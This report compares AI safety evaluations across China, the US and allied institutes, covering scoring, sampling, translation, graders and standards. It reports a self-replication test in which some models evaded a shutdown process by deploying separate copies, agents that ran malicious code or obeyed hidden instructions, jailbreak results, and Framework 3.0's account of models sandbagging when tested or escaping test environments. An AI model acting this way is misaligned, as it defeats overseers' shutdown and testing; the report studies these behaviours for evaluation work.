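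According to the method section, each task counts as either solved or failed, so a score on the seven environments with several machines should be a multiple of one seventh. Published scores such as 0.37 and 0.05 instead fit a count out of 19, so the laboratory may have given partial credit for each machine or flag. Part of the agent's prompt is also missing from the published version. An outside tester would have to ask the laboratory about the scoring and the missing part of the prompt before repeating the experiment.

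### A self-replication test with an ambiguous goal

The update also revisits the July 2025 models with a new self-replication test. The model runs as a service on a group of machines while an automated process keeps shutting down its copies. Its instructions are to keep the service available and take "appropriate measures" if the number of copies falls. The laboratory records whether the model notices the loss, decides to act, launches a new copy, and finally sets up a separate deployment that the shutdown process does not affect.

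Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the last stage in 70% of runs, DeepSeek V3 in 50% and DeepSeek R1 in none. All the results are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten runs per model. If so, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's result is about 40% to 89%.

Liu and colleagues describe the last stage as both an "escape" and task completion. A company that hired an engineer to keep a service running might want the engineer to respond this way, and the instructions do not forbid it. R1's 0% does not show much restraint, because in 60% of runs R1 did not establish that its copies were disappearing. A tester in another country could therefore accept every number and still disagree about which model behaved worst.

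### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes occasional reports on AI risks, while Concordia AI tries to track the same risks over time. In November 2025, Concordia AI launched a public monitor of models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well it refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation or answers honestly. Concordia combines the two in a Risk Index that rises with capability and falls with safety. A simple index of this kind would multiply capability by the shortfall in safety, so a model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90 would score 80 × 0.10 = 8, as would a model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 80. Concordia may weight the scores differently,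 but any such index can give a powerful, well-protected model the same result as a weaker, less protected one.

The index can also rise when safety stays the same. With a safety score of 80, an increase in capability from 50 to 65 would raise the simple index by 30%, from 10 to 13. This probably explains part of the increase in the first results, in which the highest Risk Index had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models scored far higher than others on capability but about the same on safety.

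Many of the benchmarks behind these scores are American:

| Benchmark | Developer | What it tests | Finding in the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and others | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| Cybench | Stanford University researchers | Hacking challenges | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Meta | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
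| StrongReject | University of California, Berkeley researchers | Resistance to 31 jailbreaking methods | 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% below 60 |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Honesty under pressure | Four models scored above 80, and 30% of models below 50 |

Readers cannot tell from a benchmark's name which framework ran it. Cybench, for example, comes with its own code, but testers can also run it in Inspect. Concordia and CAISI have both used Cybench, possibly with different settings.

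The choice of benchmark can affect results as much as the settings. Concordia measured refusals with two sets of harmful biology questions. 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions in SciKnowEval, which comes from Zhejiang University, but only 15% refused that share of SOSBench-Bio. A regulator that required a refusal rate above 80% would approve nearly three times as many models using SciKnowEval as using SOSBench-Bio.

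The first report's results did not favour Chinese developers. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four areas. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in cyber, biological and chemical risk, then declined. They rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biological risk and for xAI's Grok in loss of control. Open-weight models did about as well as proprietary ones on safety overall, but worse on biological risk.

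Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, has covered the later results. The report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the monitor in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. By August, the newsletter had reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

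A rise of that size is alarming if the scale stayed the same, but new versions of a monitor often use new benchmarks or weights, which could account for some of the change. The safest way to measure the rise would be to run the same models through both versions and use the difference to adjust the older scores.

### CAICT's certificates and ForesightSafety Bench

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, works more like a certification body. It started its safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance. The Chinese word for safety also means security, so CAICT's programme covers coding tools and smartphones as well as chatbots. The political scientist Jeff Ding translates and discusses CAICT's work in the newsletter ChinAI.

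In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four were Z.ai's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT judged the risk controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. None of the models was American, so the results can't be used to compare Chinese and American models.

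CAICT's results are also difficult to check, because most are anonymous. For example, it found that attempts to induce bad behaviour raised an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%, which could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Anonymity may encourage companies to submit weak models for testing, but it prevents a foreign tester from running the same model and comparing the result.

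CAICT and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group did name the model in one finding, reporting that 6% of the reasoning processes of the full version of DeepSeek R1 touched on sensitive categories. If those categories include politics, as Chinese rules on online content usually do, CAICT and CAISI may have criticised DeepSeek's models for opposite reasons. CAISI objected that the models' answers repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, while CAICT was concerned about the content of R1's reasoning.

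For 2026, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models and planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. The programme's five parts cover AI models, development platforms, applications, the use of AI for security, and infrastructure. It includes automated tests of agents and a measure of how independently AI can write code.

CAICT has kept its programme going longer than some others. In 2025 Ding reviewed three Chinese safety evaluations and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates". A safety benchmark loses value quickly without updates, because developers may train on its questions and new kinds of attack appear. Ding first thought CAICT had narrowed its focus to false statements by chatbots, but corrected this after finding its tests of coding models.

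ForesightSafety Bench, another Chinese benchmark, includes American models. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), a second-hand account on a blog, reports that jailbreaks almost never worked on Claude models but worked more than 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's rate was close to zero when testers made the same kind of request directly, so a test that used only direct requests would have given Llama and Claude nearly the same score.

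The Chinese programmes differ in how much they give a foreign tester to work with:

| Programme | American models | Names of models | What others could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Yes | Published | Cybench, from a public benchmark and stated settings |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, version 1.5 | Yes | Published | Hacking tests in part, since the scoring and prompt are unclear |
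| Concordia AI's monitor | Yes | Published | Individual benchmarks, many of them public |
| CAICT, July 2025 | No | Mostly withheld | Little, without the names |

### Where Chinese and American results agree

Chinese and American testers have reached similar conclusions about jailbreaks. CAISI found in 2025 that jailbreaking worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on American ones. In Concordia's first report, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for resistance to jailbreaks. Their figures are not comparable because they used different requests and attacks. But Concordia is a Chinese organisation with no obvious reason to favour OpenAI or Anthropic, so its result makes it less likely that CAISI's finding came only from a biased choice of tests.

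The evidence on agents is more complicated. CAISI found agents built on a DeepSeek model much easier to hijack than American ones. Liu and colleagues ran a related test with 371 cases, in which an agent looks for useful code online and finds a repository that contains malicious code. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the agent went ahead, with and without a reminder in its instructions to treat outside code as potentially unsafe:

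| Model | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7 | 20.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 93.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-max | 94.1 | 64.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.1 | 65.5 |
| Grok 4 | 94.4 | 70.0 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 88.4 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 88.2 | 86.8 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.0 | 89.2 |

Nearly all the models were about equally unsafe without the reminder. Adding it made three of the four American models much safer, while Grok 4 and the Chinese models improved less or not at all. Testers could therefore honestly report either no national gap or a large one, depending on whether their prompt included those few sentences. Another American model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each agent had behaved safely. It may have been lenient towards Gemini 3 Pro, but that would not explain Claude's result.

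Chinese and American testers mostly agree on how the models rank at hacking but draw different conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 outscored the Chinese models in PACEbench, just as American models led in CAISI's tests. CAISI presents a high score as evidence of an American lead, while Shanghai AI Laboratory presents it as evidence of greater risk, and by that measure the American models are the most dangerous. Both readings are legitimate because the same skill can help a defender or an attacker.

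The scores are much harder to compare, and they can't be used to measure how much Chinese models improved. CAISI measured 40.0% on Cybench for both DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In Concordia's first report, 40.0 was the highest Cybench score for any model, even though the monitor included the GPT and Claude families. CAISI had found the best American models well ahead of DeepSeek in hacking, so Concordia's settings probably elicited less of the strongest models' ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory measured 25% for DeepSeek R1-0528, but R1 is older than V3.1 and had only about 14 actions per challenge.

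The same problem affects simulated attacks on networks. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that no model could complete their full chain of attacks, and even the best ones stalled after breaking into the first machine. In July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. K3 is a much newer model, but the British and American testers also used a different network. AISI's own limit for that kind of test was 100 million tokens, while Shanghai AI Laboratory stopped its agents after 150 steps. Running K3 on the Shanghai network, or GPT-5.2 on the British one, would help show how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from the test settings.

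DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI assessed in May 2026, is now the closest match between models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, covers a later version, apparently from 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia's assessment, and the two agreed the payment in advance, so it did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings.

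These terms protect the result better than self-testing by the developer would, though a tester that hopes for more commissions still has some reason to be lenient. Concordia also works with other developers whose models it monitors. Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.ai. CAISI has some reason to be harsh on Chinese models, since it works for a government that wants American models to win. If Concordia and CAISI each ran the other's tests on the same version of V4 Pro, a result that both confirmed would be hard to dismiss as bias, because their incentives differ.

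## Joint tests run by several governments

Several governments have already run the same tests on the same model in different countries. Their institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's 2024 mission statement describes the institutes as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The United States was the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

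In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK took over as coordinator. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the change reflected the network's "evolving priorities". The British and American institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

China is not a member of the network and has made separate proposals for shared testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July meeting in Seoul, lists the members without mentioning China. The network has published three joint exercises, none of which lists a Chinese institution as a participant. No fourth exercise appears to be public. AISI and CAISI, both members, tested Kimi K3 together in 2026, but not as a network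 exercise.

### The three exercises

| | First trial | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | UK, Singapore, Japan |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four, all unnamed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud and leaks of private data, hacking |
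| Languages | Fourteen in the knowledge test | Ten for harmful requests | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Software | Inspect and Moonshot | Moonshot for harmful requests, Inspect for hacking | Moonshot for fraud and leaks, Inspect for hacking |
| Who ran the tests | All three leaders | Singapore, with some reruns by Japan and Australia; the UK for hacking | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, the EU and Australia for hacking |

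Moonshot, an open-source evaluation framework from Singapore, is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The United States ran tests only in the first exercise. It helped analyse the hacking results in the second and is not listed as a participant in the third.

Only the first trial has separate published scores from several institutes for the same test. In the multilingual exercise, one institute ran most of the tests and the others marked or analysed the answers. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a slightly different computing environment changed the results, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives no figure for the effect in its main findings. In the agent exercise, three institutes ran the hacking tests with different settings and pooled their results.

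### A faulty score and a difference of method

The first trial, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described on 20 November 2024, included GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. All three institutes gave Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's institute recorded a score of 89.9%, while the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) recorded 96.4%.

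The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was output parsing, the step in which the software extracts the final answer from the model's text. The other was the limit on how long the model could reason. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, which means that the test, not the model, had caused more than 60% of the errors Singapore first recorded.

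The British score was 94.8%, about 21 fewer correct answers than the American score on a benchmark of 1,319 questions. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples. The British apparently used different ones, which may explain the remaining gap.

The scores differed more on the second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, even though nobody made a mistake on it. The benchmark tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. Its F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

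| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The American testers had spent extra time improving their prompt for this benchmark. They changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so readers can't tell from the scores which change helped more.

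Shared benchmark code would have prevented the parsing error in the mathematics test, but not the gap in the reading test, which came from the prompts. The institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot in this trial, but the network does not say which institute used which, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the choice of framework mattered.

For the hacking tests in the second exercise, the members used Inspect and agreed on the prompts and scaffold beforehand. They set a limit of 100 messages and ten runs per task, which came to 800 runs of Cybench in English and Korean and 130,000 of a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this preparation sped up the review and saved time that members might have spent reconciling their interpretations.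 The exercise is evidence that shared software saves work, but because the UK ran all the tests, it doesn't show that two institutes using the same software will get the same score.

### Sampling settings

The agent exercise tested the effect of individual settings more systematically. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on CAISI's version of Cybench and on the 79 hacking tasks of Intercode. They started from a common set-up in Inspect and then changed one setting at a time. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the models Model E and Model F. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office was one of the three testers.

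One of these settings was temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. At temperature T, the software raises the probability p of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 85%, 12% and 3% at a temperature of 1, the third token's probability drops to 0.2% at 0.55 and rises to 4.4% at 1.15. An agent writes thousands of tokens, so at the higher temperature it will choose unlikely tokens much more often.

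Another setting, top-p, can cancel much of this effect. If top-p is 0.95, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a combined probability of 95%. In the example, it would discard the third token at both temperatures.

As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's success rate hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest this was because Model F had a top-p of 0.95 and could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens, while Model E had no such restrictions. Two laboratories that report the same temperature may therefore have given their models very different amounts of randomness. The report's closing summary mistakenly swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F.

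Other settings mattered less. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Rewording the agents' instructions had no significant effect overall. When the testers removed the Python tool, the agents usually managed to run Python through the command line, but they used far more tokens.

The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks but only 10.5% of Cybench tasks, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Two countries that each report a "hacking" score for the same model could differ by more than 50 points just because they used different benchmarks.

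### Broken tasks

Some of the failures in the hacking tests had little to do with the models' ability. One Intercode task required a file from the internet. Testers could open the file in an ordinary browser, but the agents could not reach it from the sandbox, and both models failed the task all ten times. The instructions for another task named the file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. A more capable model might have worked around many of these problems.

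Shared software can make this kind of error harder to notice. If every institute runs the same broken task, their scores will agree but all understate what the model can do. The testers found these faults by examining logs, and could not have found them just by comparing scores between countries.

### Translation

In the multilingual exercise, about 700 English prompts were translated into nine languages. Most were requests for help with something harmful. Small changes in wording altered what some prompts tested. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy". A model that refused the English prompt and answered the Malay one would look less safe in Malay, even though the Malay request was more innocent.

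Whether a prompt asks for something illegal can also depend on the country. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese and judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt was about the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada, so helping the user would not have broken the law there.

Testing agents made translation harder because the testers had to translate parts of the simulated tools as well as the tasks. These tools imitated actions such as reading a file or sending money. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could not find the record it needed. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools but could not fully test all of them.

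Some of these failures made models look safer. When a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agents obeyed it less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to the models' weaker ability to follow instructions and use tools in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking results had a similar problem, because a model that could not hack received a high safety score.

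Using the same framework does not correct a bad translation. Native speakers have to check the prompts and, in agent tests, that each task still matches its tools.

### Automatic graders and human annotators

In the multilingual exercise, a third model graded all the responses, and people from the participating institutes then checked its verdicts. Human and automatic verdicts differed most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In four of the ten languages, including English, they differed in no more than 5% of cases.

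Japan's institute published the details for 400 responses from each model:

| | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 | 41 |
| Second model | 30 | 11 |

People agreed with all 52 of the grader's flags, but the grader missed more than half of the responses that people considered unacceptable. Across the languages, its most common mistake was accepting a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help.

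The graders did worse when judging agents. Seah and colleagues report that one disagreed with human annotators in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and another in 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient but were too strict in Mandarin, so testers can't apply the same correction to the results in every language.

Part of the increase may come from a change in procedure. Annotators in the multilingual exercise could see the automatic grader's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. In the agent exercise, Singapore put the automatic grader's verdicts on a separate sheet.

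Human annotators also disagreed. When asked about disabling copyright protection, the models gave similar answers in English and French, but the English annotator thought the answer was too vague to be useful to a criminal, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

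Teams can calculate different pass rates from the same marks. In the agent exercise, the Canadian team reports a 57.1% pass rate for one model in English, and the French team reports 60%. Both figures are consistent with 89 passes if the Canadian team divided by all 156 tasks and the French team left out seven or eight that annotators could not assess. Institutes can remove such differences by using the same formula. They can also use the same grader everywhere, as Singapore did, but its mistakes will still vary by language.

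### What partners' tests can show about rivals

The first trial gives a rough measure of how much honest testers' scores can differ. Three friendly institutes tested the same model on public benchmarks and got scores that differed by 6.5 points in mathematics and 9.4 in reading. DeepSeek's own score for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified was 6.6 points above CAISI's, but a gap of that size is not good evidence that either side was dishonest.

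The partners could explain the gap between their results because their experts met weekly and shared code and logs. DeepSeek and CAISI do not seem to have compared logs. The exercises can't show whether rivals would do this, particularly for a sensitive test that one side expected to lose. They also didn't test whether an institute could detect a partner that hid bad runs, since the participants had little reason to cheat.

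A Chinese institution could repeat parts of the exercises without joining the network. Llama 3.1 and the prompts from the multilingual exercise are available for download, and Chinese annotators could mark the Mandarin responses, which Australia's institute marked in the original. The agent exercise would be harder to repeat because the report does not name the models.

If China joined, the question of who sets the rules would arise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes Kenya's part in the multilingual exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya marked and analysed the Kiswahili responses, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. It had somewhat more influence in the agent exercise, for which it wrote ten of the fraud tasks. China would probably want a larger role than Kenya had in either exercise before it accepted the results as a common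 standard.

### The network's advice to testers

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. For example, testers should state their aim before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also report the uncertainty in their results and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

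A longer guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It says that testers comparing models should always score answers the same way, but may adapt the prompt to each model to find out what it can do at its best. CAISI did this when it used Z.ai's own prompt to test GLM-5.2. The guide also says that testers should record every change they try and its effect.

The guide recommends dividing a benchmark into separate parts so that testers don't tune a prompt on the questions that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. NAAIMES notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage. On Cybench, a final test using 25% of the benchmark would have only ten tasks. If a model solved four of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 69%, too wide for most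 comparisons.

The guide also asks testers to keep full logs and record the model's version, its provider and the exact code. A model's abilities can vary with the provider, so testers should check whether their early results are close to published scores. The guide names Inspect and Moonshot as examples of suitable software but does not require either.

It does not cover tests of agents or of how well safeguards withstand attack. Many of the tests that CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory have run on models from each other's countries are of these two kinds. The network plans to give particular attention to agents next.

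The members have not settled what testers should prioritize when money and time are short, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone. They also disagree on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm.

Another open question is how much testers should reveal. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* for enough detail that others can understand and trust the results. According to UK AISI, the Canadian proposal would still let testers withhold dangerous biological, chemical or hacking questions and details of jailbreaks. A foreign institute would then have to decide whether to trust the result without being able to repeat the test.

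## Official standards and talks on mutual recognition of tests

A government that wants other countries to accept its test results can start by publishing the methods testers must follow and the score needed to pass. China has done this in unusual detail for chatbots and other generative AI services. American, British and EU documents mostly advise on methods and let the company or department concerned set the passing score.

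### China's pass marks for generative AI

The Chinese rules are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, proposed and administers it. The standard mainly covers services that could shape public opinion, and it supports their registration with the authorities. It is formally a recommendation, but companies that must register have good reason to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely.

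The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", a group that includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination. The rest are commercial violations such as unfair competition, violations of people's rights such as defamation, and badly wrong or useless answers from sensitive services such as medical advice.

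To test a model, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every risk and every language the service supports. It has to update the bank at least once a month. It builds two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, to test whether the model refuses what it should and answers what it should. It then draws random samples:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
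|---|---|---|
| Answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Answers, screened by software | 1,000 questions | 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
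| Training data, screened by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |

The questions a model should answer cover subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that refused to discuss Chinese politics at all would probably fail.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any filter has processed it, so a company can't reach it by adding a guard classifier that blocks bad answers. In its 2026 tests, CAISI instead left the companies' external filters on for American models. A Chinese and an American report on the same service could differ for this reason alone.

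Companies can still use guard classifiers under the standard, which requires them to screen users' messages with keywords, "classification models" and other means. They can use the same tools for the software checks in the table. The classifiers should cover all 31 risks, but the standard does not prescribe a product. Neither Llama Guard 4 nor Qwen3Guard has a category for unfair competition, for example, so a company using either would have to add categories or combine it with another tool.

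The choice of classifier can decide whether a model passes, because the standard requires a rate of at least 90% acceptable answers in both the human check and the classifier check. Suppose a model gives 60 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. Human readers would pass this model. One classifier catches all 60 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 940, or 47 answers. The measured rate is then 89.3%, and the model fails. Another classifier also catches all 60 but wrongly flags only 2% of the others, or 19 answers, so the rate is 92.1% and the model passes.

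The mix of questions matters too. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, which adds up to 1,130. The company decides what to ask in the remaining 870. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 20% of the questions on socialist core values and 2% of the rest. Two companies that both followed the standard could get these results for it:

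| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on socialist core values | 400 | 1,270 |
| Other questions | 1,600 | 730 |
| Unacceptable answers expected in a sample of 1,000 | 56 | 134 |
| Rate of acceptable answers | 94.4% | 86.6% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Chance has a smaller effect. A model whose true rate is 89% would pass a single check of 1,000 answers about one time in six.

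China has set a national pass threshold but has not standardized the questions, even for its own companies. A foreign institute told only that a model had passed would not know how hard the questions were or who had marked the answers. The monthly updates make it less likely that a model has learned the questions, but they also make results from different months harder to compare.

### Evaluation in Framework 3.0

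TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, covers risks from agents, robots and AI-assisted hacking as well as chatbot output. It grades risks by how people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says research institutes and companies helped draft the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

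The Framework is non-binding guidance. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview published by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and says companies may also follow it to win users' trust.

The main evaluation risk in the Framework is that tests may stop working. TC260 includes in its list of risks models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities. It describes models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and others that broke out of their test environment into real systems to improve their scores. A sample of 1,000 answers gives little protection against a model that behaves well only when it recognises the test.

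In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on China National Radio's website (央广网), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, with tests that change as the technology does. In the same article, Wang Zhiwei, from a technical centre under the internet regulator, said China urgently needs routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. The national standard, which requires companies to use classifiers for screening, had by then been in force for ten months, but by Wang's account the country still lacked adequate routine tests of how well such safeguards work.

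Earlier versions of the Framework had moved in this direction. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in the 2025 version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, described the 2024 version as a neutral "toolbox" that other countries could adapt. Such a toolbox would be easier to export than the national standard's list of 31 risks, several of which depend on China's political system.

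### American, British and EU documents

The United States relies more on voluntary tests. In August 2026 the White House finalised a programme of government-coordinated pre-release evaluations and invited Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to take part, according to AI Governance Weekly (2026). NIST's November draft guidance covers how to measure uplift.

British officials have written rules for the government's own use of AI. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post on a government technology blog, recommends both evaluating an AI model and testing the whole system that contains it, including the interfaces. The cross-government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* sets a minimum baseline for systems that affect the public and lets each department adapt it. A department that uses a model to process benefit claims may therefore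 set stricter requirements than one that uses a model to summarise meetings.

The EU's Code of Practice is for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must write a safety framework before release and analyse severe risks with methods such as simulations and adversarial testing. They must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they continue, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

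The international network's July 2026 guide comes closest to an official endorsement of a tool, giving Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of suitable software. NAAIMES limits the guide mostly to tests of capability and leaves out how to build a new evaluation. The Chinese standard explains at length how to build a question bank but lets the company choose the software that runs the questions. A tester could in principle use both documents by running a TC260 question bank in Inspect and recording the settings that the network recommends.

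The tests in these documents also measure different things, which is a harder problem. China's numerical pass marks apply to the content of answers and training data, while CAISI and AISI have concentrated on what models can do, especially in hacking. A model could pass every check in the Chinese table and still be able to carry out a cyberattack, so a certificate for one kind of test cannot replace a certificate for the other. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, identifies a related gap in company testing, which often looks for dangerous abilities instead of verifying that a model is safe or reliable.

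The two sides' rules on political content can directly conflict. If a chatbot accurately describes how the Chinese army suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Chinese assessors could class the answer as harm to the national image. Repeating the Chinese government's account instead would count against the chatbot in CAISI's test of party narratives. Better software can't resolve this disagreement, and a mutual recognition agreement would probably have to leave out political content.

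### China's proposal for mutually recognised tests

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, makes 13 proposals for international cooperation. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the conference, reports that one of them is a risk-testing system with shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. The plan also calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and for countries to share information about threats.

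Mutual recognition would be much harder to establish than a shared platform because countries would also need to agree on which laboratories to trust, how to inspect them and what to do when a result proves wrong. Concordia AI considers the plan's practical effect uncertain because it was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and no public body is clearly responsible for carrying it out.

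At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai, though China gave few details at the time. Framework 3.0 now names the World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative and open platform for international work. But the Framework's principles still list aligning technical standards as a goal, not as completed work.

At the 2026 conference, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reviewed developments since the plan in a report by Yao (2026) in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*. Although a university can study such a platform, only governments can commit their regulators to accept foreign test results.

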